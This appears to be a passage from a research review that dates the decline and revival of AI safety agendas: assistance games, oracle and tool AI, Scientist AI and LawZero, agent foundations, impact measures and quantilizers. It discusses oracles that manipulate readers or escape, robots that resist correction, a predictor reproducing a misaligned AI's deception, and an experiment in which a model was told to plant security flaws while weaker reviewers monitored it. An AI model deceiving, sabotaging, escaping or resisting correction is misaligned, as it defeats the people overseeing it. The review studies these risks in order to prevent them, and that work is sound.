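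In a household planning test, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It also beat a version that always asked by about six percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned for longer. However, language models played the users, and the method looks only one question ahead. It also depends on the model's judgement of what a user might mean, so it could miss the right interpretation.

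Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, returned to the theory in July. They identified a class of games that a robot can solve exactly in one step, and showed how a robot that takes actions at face value can become impossible to correct. Suppose a person wants shape A, which requires the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. If the robot's initial belief in A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

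$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b = 0.3$ this is only 46%, so the robot builds B. The person has no way to stop it, because a block on top would also have pointed to B. A robot that expects people to choose informative actions infers that the goal is A, because someone who wanted B would have built upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting informative actions makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate, which partly answers the concern in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*.

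*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), from the same month, covers assistants that learn over repeated rounds. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the framework, because being unsure which goal a person has is different from being unsure whether they have a single consistent goal. None of the experiments above addresses this objection, since the person in each has a definite goal or reward.

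### The dated record

The assistance games proposal dates from June 2016. A 2014 model of assistance by Alan Fern and colleagues also included a goal hidden from the assistant, but it treated the person as part of the environment, with no incentive to teach the assistant.

| Evidence | Record | Dormant interval | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, all work on the method | papers in most years from 2016 to 2024 | none | none |
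| Publications, only the small-scale games that Laidlaw and colleagues list | nothing between April 2020 and May 2024 | 4 years 1 month | 7 years 11 months |
| Staffed group | the Center, from August 2016; number working on the method unknown | none | none |
| Funding | grants to the Center covering August 2016 to about January 2026; share for the method unknown | none | none |
| Size of problem solved (not one of the three indicators) | fewer than 20 goals until April 2025 | not applicable | 8 years 10 months |

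Under the definition, assistance games never went dormant, so they have no lag. Counting instead until the method first worked on a large problem gives a lag of almost nine years. That delay wasn't due to a lack of language models, because AssistanceZero doesn't use one, and the program it extends dates from December 2017.

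## Oracle AI and tool AI

Corrigibility and assistance games try to make a machine's actions safe. A simpler idea is to build a machine that doesn't act. An oracle AI answers questions, and a tool AI works out options and displays them, but people decide what to do.

Researchers made most of the arguments for and against this idea between 2012 and 2019. It had no research group or substantial funding of its own until 2025, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals.

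### Two proposals from 2012

Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that researchers who worried about advanced AI came to model it in the 2000s as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Whatever its goal, such an agent has reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, because a clever enough system could manipulate its readers through its answers.

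Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in May 2012 while criticising the organisation that became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which finds the fastest route and shows it to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. If advanced AI could work like Google Maps, researchers might not need to solve the problem of giving an agent exactly the right goals.

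The oracle in the Oxford paper may have goals, so its operators have to control it. Karnofsky's tool has no goals beyond performing its calculation, which makes it the closer precursor to Bengio's design.

### The objections of Yudkowsky and Gwern

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in June 2012 that planning software would have to choose which consequences of a plan to show its user. A driver cares about a few properties of a route and can see most of them on the map, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of side effects. If the software leaves out one that the user would have cared about, the user may approve a harmful plan. Choosing well requires knowing what people value, which is much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

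The writer Gwern Branwen raised an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Even if tools are safe, their users will be tempted to turn them into agents. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to one that trades by itself. Agents can also choose their own experiments and decide what to compute next, so they may learn faster and get better even at answering questions.

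Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019) responds to the economic argument. Competition pushes people to automate fast, routine work but gives them little reason to hand over strategic decisions. For example, a government choosing an energy policy loses almost nothing by spending a week considering the options its software produced.

This answer is compatible with most of Gwern's prediction. Bengio called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026), and said AI agents had progressed exponentially since then.

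### Work during the thin years

Armstrong returned to the subject in November 2017 with Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. They pessimistically assumed that the oracle is an agent that will use its answers to escape if it can. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. A doctor could ask it which of ten approved drugs to try, and it could name one but not add arguments to persuade the doctor.

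The other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing people. Occasionally, a random event $E$ hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores its accuracy. Whenever people do read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero. Its expected reward for an answer $a$ is therefore

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy of } a \mid E]$$

Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail. An ordinary oracle that earns reward for correct forecasts could predict failure, start a panic and be proved right. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from a panic, because it earns reward only when nobody has seen the forecast. The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, while the person asking usually wants to act on that answer.

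Drexler's 2019 report moved further from the original idea, describing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might design bridges, another test the designs for weaknesses and a third estimate costs, while an engineer chooses which design to use. Together, such services could match a superintelligent agent's abilities, including developing new AI, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal. Drexler also argued that people could stop oracles from colluding by giving them different training and no shared memory.

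Language models made the idea more concrete, since their initial training only teaches them to predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considered using such a model to predict the world. A user might ask for the text of an alignment paper from ten years in the future. But if the model predicts that AI will write most papers by then, it may produce what a misaligned AI would write, including any deception. Other researchers worked on scoring rules that give a predictor no incentive to manipulate outcomes.

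Whether this work ended the dormancy depends on how closely it followed the original proposals. The 2017 paper clearly belongs to the agenda, but nothing similar followed within two years. Drexler also aims to avoid relying on a single powerful agent, but many of the services he describes act in the world, so his report is better classed as later work on the same problem.

The 2023 work is a stronger candidate for the revival. It is about getting useful answers from a system that only predicts, and more papers followed within two years. But it mostly covers how to use language models that companies have already trained, whereas the older agenda was about what to build. February 2023 is therefore the earliest defensible date for the revival. August 2024 is easier to defend, because a staffed group and large grants followed the work published then.

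### A Bayesian oracle that checks actions

Bengio has said that ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, led him to turn to safety research. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalls realising that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Work on what became LawZero began in spring 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026).

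That August, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied an oracle that estimates the risk of an agent's proposed action and blocks it if the risk is too high. The difficulty is that several theories about the world may fit the data, and they may disagree about the risk. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm if true | Product |
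|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 10%. An oracle that blocked actions above 15% would allow this one, even though it is too dangerous if B or C is true. Using the highest risk under any theory, 90%, would be safe but nearly useless, since some far-fetched theory predicts disaster for almost any action. Bengio and colleagues instead take the theory with the largest product, which is B, and use its risk estimate of 20%. This is above the 15% limit, so the oracle blocks the action.

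In symbols, for an action in context $x$, data $D$ and harm $H$, the cautious theory is

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The paper proves that once there is enough independent data, the risk under the true theory $\tau^*$ is no higher than the risk under $\tilde\tau$:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

The theorem guarantees a safe estimate only with enough data, and it doesn't specify how much is enough. If C is the true theory in the example, the real risk is 90%, and the estimate of 20% is far too low because the data do not yet favour C. The theorem also requires the true theory to be among those considered, and a version for non-independent data holds only with some probability.

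### How Scientist AI works

In February 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors set out a broader design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The paper proposes using Scientist AI for scientific research, monitoring AI agents, and helping people build more capable AI safely.

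Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. It has three stages:

1. Software labels the training data. If someone writes online that the Earth is flat, the data record that this person made the claim on that date. The shape of the Earth remains a separate question for the system to work out.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges each one and averages over the suggestions.
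3. Before the system releases an answer or allows an action, the Predictor estimates how much this would raise the risk of harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer or blocks the action.

The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from picking up human drives. An ordinary language model that learns to continue a text in which someone pleads not to die may end up making the same plea itself, while the Predictor treats the text as evidence about its author.

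In the third stage, the system compares the log-odds of harm with and without the release, and blocks the release if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of harm if it goes ahead, $p_0$ is the probability if it abstains, and $\alpha$ is a limit that people set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. If the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1% (invented figures), the difference is about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it.

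The training process must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of releasing a prediction never feed back into training. In the bank example, the Predictor would learn from a fixed record of past banks and would get no credit for a forecast that came true by causing a panic. This serves the same purpose as the counterfactual oracle. The 2026 paper cites the 2012 work on oracles and takes inspiration from a 2017 version of the counterfactual idea. These references provide the documented link that a revival requires. Earlier researchers mostly planned to contain a finished superintelligence, while Bengio and colleagues want to train one that never develops preferences.

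### What the safety proof leaves open

The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past the check in the third stage, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. If a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be $10^{-20}$. Training would not directly favour that combination, because it never rewards the results.

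The argument is plausible for hidden goals that arise by accident, but much weaker for errors with a common cause. If the training data contained little information about some kind of harm, the Predictor could underestimate that harm everywhere. The proof does not cover this case, because it measures risk by what the data support and not by the actual state of the world. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, and they specify what the labelling software must achieve without giving an algorithm for it.

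Even an honest predictor may have freedom to steer events. Suppose depositors stay calm if the system gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, and the true chance is then 5%. If it announces 90%, they panic and the true chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so honesty doesn't settle which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a capable system could manipulate any rule for choosing between them to produce outcomes it favours, and proposes reporting a set of answers instead of a single one.

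*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against using Scientist AI to filter the prompts that reach a more powerful agent, proving that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. It adds that if the filter is as intelligent as the agent, the untrusted agent may be unnecessary. This assumes the two systems are interchangeable, but a company may want the agent because it is better at acting, not because it knows more.

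Bengio has also softened the claim that the system is not an agent. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he accepted that he could have explained this emphasis better. People can build an agent around the Predictor by having ordinary code choose actions and the Predictor check them. This makes the design more useful and partly avoids Gwern's objection, since companies could keep their agents and add the Predictor as a safeguard. But the safety of the whole system then depends on that code and on the people who set the limit.

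### LawZero's money, staff and results

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025, three to four months after the Scientist AI paper and about ten months after the Bayesian oracle paper. It already had more than 15 researchers and donations from Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and others. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported initial funding of $30 million. By 25 August, a grant from the Gates Foundation had brought the total to over US$35 million, according to LawZero (2025).

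Patriquin reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff by July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year. NVIDIA donated computing resources that month, according to LawZero (2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The Logic reported that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero seven months earlier.

In the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, Arb Research estimated 1–10 FTEs for Scientist AI, but LawZero had reported more than 15 researchers almost six months before that edition's cut-off date. Some of those researchers may have worked part-time or on other projects.

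The technical results are much more modest than the funding. The experiments on LawZero's research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one associated with training and the other sometimes used when running a model. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training, which matters for safety tests, but the experiments don't show that Scientist AI works.

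LawZero's immediate aim in July 2026 was a safeguard that companies could attach to existing models. If the restart began in spring 2024, more than two and a half years had passed by December 2026 without a working Scientist AI that others could use. Money and a well-known leader brought together a staffed group within months of the first papers, but they have not made the engineering as fast.

### The dated record

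| Oracle and tool AI | Date or interval |
|---|---|
| Proposal | May 2012 (Karnofsky); the Oxford paper on oracles appeared the same year |
| Last work before the gap | November 2017, or January 2019 if Drexler's report counts |
| Revival | August 2024, or February 2023 if the work on predictive models counts |
| Follow-up | Scientist AI paper in February 2025, LawZero in June 2025 |
| Dormant interval | 4 years 1 month to 6 years 9 months |
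| Total lag | 10 years 9 months to 12 years 3 months |
| Restart time | more than two and a half years from spring 2024, and still open |

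## Agent foundations, impact measures and quantilizers

Agent foundations, impact measures and quantilizers date from 2014 to 2016, and none of them has clearly returned. Most of the agendas covered so far either came back or never quite stopped. Counting only those would make revival look faster and more certain than it is, because an agenda that never returns has no revival time to measure.

### The 2014 agenda

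In December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, who also co-wrote the corrigibility paper, set out agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, as a research programme. They wanted to work out how a highly capable agent should reason and make decisions, leaving aside whether any computer could carry out the reasoning. Chess was a precedent for this approach. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a large enough computer could play perfectly, and the programs that later beat people approximated that procedure. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could yet write down even an impractical procedure for an agent acting in the real world.

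| Problem | Why standard theory falls short |
|---|---|
| World models | The agent is part of the world it predicts, so it can't hold a complete model of that world |
| Decision theory | An agent that faces copies of itself can't treat its choice as independent of theirs |
| Logical uncertainty | Probability theory doesn't tell a reasoner how confident to be in an unproved mathematical claim |
| Trust in successors | An agent that builds a smarter successor can't check all of the successor's reasoning in advance |

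The agenda also covered corrigibility and how a machine might learn what people value.

### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result is about logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The definition of π determines its $10^{100}$th digit, so an ideal reasoner would give "that digit is a 7" a probability of 0 or 1. Anyone who can't calculate the digit should presumably say 10%, but the theory doesn't justify that answer.

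Garrabrant and colleagues treat such probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for a share in every mathematical statement, and a share pays \$1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs. Traders, which are simple programs, buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Write $T_i$ for a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, $D_n$ for the statements proved by day $n$, and $W$ for any assignment of true and false that doesn't contradict $D_n$. The trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings,

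$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a fixed sum. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

Suppose the reasoner priced shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for many distant digits of π, with each share paying \$1 if the digit is a 7. A trader could sell one share per digit. After 1,000 digits, the trader would have taken in \$300 and paid out about \$100, and could carry on indefinitely. A logical inductor's price therefore has to fall towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits.

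The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this condition. Each day it adds one more trader, limits every trader's budget, and combines all their trades into a single strategy. It then searches for prices at which that strategy can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders aren't allowed to switch abruptly from buying to selling. The strategy's total gain over all days is therefore at most \$1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on).

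A logical inductor's prices eventually obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list true statements of some type, the inductor also learns the pattern and prices them near \$1 before it sees the proofs, even if proving each one takes far longer than listing it. But these guarantees hold only in the long run and don't limit how wrong the prices can be on any given day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It defines good reasoning about mathematics, much as Shannon defined perfect chess, but nobody has found a practical approximation that would make it useful for building safe AI.

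### MIRI's retreat

MIRI moved away from agent foundations in stages. In November 2018, it announced new research directions that involved more engineering, to be pursued alongside agent foundations, and said it would keep most of its results private by default. In December 2020, it reported that the newer research had largely failed and that it was reconsidering its strategy. In January 2024, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. That December, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reported that "MIRI is a policy org now".

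None of these announcements refuted agent foundations. In 2020, MIRI had lost confidence in a different programme, and by 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without political limits on AI. People had therefore shelved the agenda because their timelines were short, although some of its supporters now hope that AI systems could finish the theory.

### A smaller share without fewer papers

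The number of papers in this area barely changed, even as their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, a drop that Silva and Oduro reported in November 2026.

| Main-track papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
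| Agent foundations per 10,000 accepted papers | 8.6 | 4.0 |

Silva and Oduro counted 37 agent foundations papers from 2020 to 2025. Output was flat, averaging just under six papers a year from 2021 to 2024, while the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations would have needed 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share of that total.

The 2020 share is imprecise. There were only 34 safety papers that year, so one more or less would have moved it by about three percentage points, and Silva and Oduro flag shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50. A standard 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 34 runs from about 8% to 34%, but even the lower end is far above 0.6%. The rise from six papers to eight means little. When a second language model repeated the classification, the two models assigned the same broad topic to 85% of papers, so a couple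 of mislabelled papers could erase the rise.

These counts also can't show when the agenda peaked, because they begin two years after MIRI's change of direction and *Logical Induction* did not appear at any of the ten conferences.

### Who still works on agent foundations

Alex Altair runs Dovetail, a group that tries to formalise ideas such as agency and structure. The 2024 review estimated it at two full-time equivalents, with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and described its output as mostly exposition. In 2025 Altair published a retrospective on a Dovetail fellowship, so the group was at least training newcomers.

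Arb Research listed ten outputs under agent foundations for 2025, including two by Altair and four by Cole Wyeth, alone or with others. One of Wyeth's papers, with Marcus Hutter, formalises what goes wrong when a standard model of a perfect agent has to treat itself as part of the world, which is the first problem in the 2014 agenda. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, is the only researcher named in a separate entry on agents that modify themselves without losing their goals. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, are listed under a different heading for work on how minds form concepts. So MIRI's researchers have kept publishing, but no longer as a team.

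The best-funded branch is the learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018. It tries to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, and then to define what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Much of the work develops infra-Bayesianism, a response to the problem that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Instead of a single probability distribution, the agent keeps a set $\mathcal{H}$ of them and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

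$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 points in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. In the worst case, a 60% chance of rain, leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, so the agent takes it. An agent that settled on a 40% chance of rain would expect 6 points from leaving the umbrella, so it would go without one and get wet more often than expected if the true chance were 60%.

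| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated FTEs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Funders | MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures, Lightspeed | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Announced sum | none | $123,000 for 2023–24 | none |

ARIA is a British government agency that funds high-risk research, and Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* still listed MIRI as a funder in 2023. Two public bodies have since joined. This is the best sign of renewal because it makes the agenda less dependent on a few private donors. But the number of people has hardly changed, and the sums are small. Dovetail's \$60,000 and Kosoy's \$123,000 together equal about 0.6% of LawZero's initial \$30 million.

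A handful of people in several places still work on agent foundations. These estimates don't include any group that started after November 2025, when the latest review closed.

### Impact measures

An impact measure penalises an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. If a designer tells a robot to carry a box across a room and forgets to mention a vase in the way, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. The designer can't list everything the robot shouldn't break, so the penalty has to cover side effects that nobody thought of.

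Dario Amodei and colleagues proposed research on such penalties in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, and Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein wrote about low-impact AI in May 2017. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues then developed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The robot would be penalised for breaking the vase because it could no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

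Attainable utility preservation (AUP), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be almost arbitrary, and the agent loses points if an action changes how well it could pursue them. As Overman and Bayati (2026) set it out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent maximises

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

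Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $a_0$ is a baseline action such as waiting, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

Take three auxiliary goals for the robot, with invented values: filling the vase with flowers, reaching the door and stacking books.

| Action | Task reward | Flowers | Door | Books | Penalty before λ | Score if λ = 5 |
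|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight and break the vase | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 8.00 |
| Go round the vase | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5/10 = 0.05 | 8.75 |

The robot goes round the vase. It would break the vase if $\lambda$ were below about 2.9, and it would do nothing if $\lambda$ were above 180. AUP also penalises gains in ability. If the robot picked up a master key that raised its value for reaching the door from 5 to 9, it would get the same penalty as for breaking the vase. This is meant to discourage an agent from gathering power that its task doesn't need.

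Overman and Bayati point out that AUP gives designers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. AUP also requires calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, which is feasible in a small grid but not for a language model using the internet. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a more basic limitation: AUP and a related method by Krakovna protect the agent's own options. A robot that locked someone in a room might incur no penalty if its auxiliary goals didn't involve that person.

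The main work on impact measures ended in 2020. AUP appeared at a conference that February, and in October Krakovna and colleagues posted a related method that rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Turner's later theorems on power-seeking don't count here, for the same reason they don't count towards corrigibility. Papers that merely cite AUP don't count either, such as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which uses a different method to construct goals that accept updates.

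### An AUP penalty for language models

Overman and Bayati's paper of May 2026 is a better candidate. They keep AUP's penalty but replace the $Q_i$ with scores from weaker AI reviewers. An action pays a penalty if the reviewers score it very differently from a cautious baseline. The system also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, $\alpha$ is the harm rate that the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\eta$ = 0.3, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which steers the system towards a rate of 1 in 20.

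They tested this on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, using different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing a few random files from the project. The minimal patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline.

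| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| AUP-style penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| AUP-style penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method comes close to its targets, but the penalty seems to contribute little. If someone ignored the reviewers, took the thorough patch at random 9% of the time and otherwise used the minimal one, about 5% of the chosen patches would again contain a planted flaw, and about 13.5% of the problems would be solved. Random choice at the 21% flaw rate would solve about 18.5%. The reviewers' scores therefore added roughly one percentage point, or three problems out of 300. The adjustment rule accounted for most of the result, and it requires feedback after every patch on whether the patch contained a flaw. Overman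 and Bayati acknowledge that such feedback is often sparse or unreliable in practice, and that their method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes.

The results were better in text-based adventure games that record unethical choices. In one game, with a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% without any loss of reward.

This may no longer count as an impact measure, because AUP measured how an action changes what the agent can do, whereas these scores reflect what the reviewers think of the action. Still, the paper takes its penalty directly from AUP and compares its method with the original in a grid world, so it meets the requirements of a recognisable method and a documented link. Nobody has followed it up yet, so it is a provisional revival at most.

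Developers of AI agents have meanwhile worked on the underlying problem using other methods. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the POLAR system blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and Progent gives an agent only the permissions that each step needs. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, lets providers label their tools as destructive or read-only, but agents can ignore the labels. These safeguards share the aim of relative reachability, but they rely on someone to identify the dangerous actions. They don't calculate a penalty from what the agent can still reach, so they count as later work on the same problem.

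### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilizers in November 2015. Like impact measures, they are meant to limit the damage when an AI system has a slightly wrong goal. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action is likely to find one that scores well because of a mistake in the goal. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the actions a person might ordinarily take.

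More exactly, let $P$ be a base distribution over actions, for example the plans a competent manager might come up with. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability, and samples from those in proportion to $P$. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as

$$M_q = \inf\{\, M : P(\text{utility} > M) \le q \,\}$$

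If several actions tie at the cut-off, the quantilizer includes them with just enough probability to fill the fraction.

The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. The kept actions had a total probability of $q$ and now have a total of 1, so each is at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. The others have a probability of zero. For every action, then,

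$$Q(a) \le \frac{P(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of each action, which the designers needn't know. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a manager's plans for raising sales would cause a disaster costing £1 million, so the expected cost of a plan picked at random is £100. If the disastrous plan scores highest, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1% picks it at most 1% of the time, so its expected cost is at most £10,000. With $q$ = 10%, the limit falls to £1,000, but the plans score lower on average. With $q$ = 0.01%, the limit is £1 million, the same as the maximiser's expected cost.

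The limit is only as good as the base distribution. If ordinary plans are already risky, multiplying their expected cost by 100 may be intolerable. The limit also weakens quickly over several decisions. An agent that quantilizes three successive decisions separately with $q$ = 10% could raise the expected cost by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision rules, using a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Without a base drawn from human behaviour, quantilizing gives no particular protection against power-seeking.

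*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied the idea to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 10,000 states, and the observed reward is corrupted in 100 of them. The paper's formula sets the threshold at $1 - \sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.9$. About 1,000 states have a true reward above 0.9, so at most about one in ten of the candidates is corrupted. The agent can therefore expect a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while an agent that picked the state with the highest observed reward might get nothing.

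In a 2019 workshop paper, Ryan Carey examined how far quantilizing reduces specification gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Little work on quantilizers followed. The Shallow Reviews list them under "mild optimisation", which covers any attempt to make AI settle for good enough. The staffing estimate for that entry rose from about two FTEs in 2023 to 10–50 in 2025, but the increase doesn't reflect a revival of quantilizers. Of the four outputs listed for 2025, one is the MONA paper on approval, and the other three are Roland Pihlakas's work, some of it with a co-author, on agents that keep several quantities in balance.

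Language models have made quantilizers much easier to build, since a model trained on human text is a rough base distribution. Developers often sample several answers and keep the best, as Khan and colleagues did when they chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments in their debate experiment. The chance that a particular bad answer appears among $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its usual probability, so the expected harm rises by at most a factor of $n$, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. But people adopted this technique because it improves answers, and there is no documented influence from Taylor's proposal, so it does not count as a revival.

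The closest test on language models is probably *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, which the 2024 review lists under reward learning. They studied training that keeps a model close to a trusted base policy, a looser relative of quantilizing. They argued that this protection becomes unreliable when the base policy is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, because such a model assigns some probability to strange behaviour in new situations. Experiments with a language model gave this argument some support. Quantilizers have the same problem, since nobody can sample directly from what a careful person would do.

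### Three dated records

Agent foundations is partly revived. MIRI's programme ended in 2024 and no group of comparable size has replaced it, but researchers never stopped publishing papers, and a few have new funders. Impact measures are also partly revived, based on one paper that needs a follow-up by May 2028. Quantilizers are a censored case because related techniques have spread, but sustained work on the proposal itself has not resumed.

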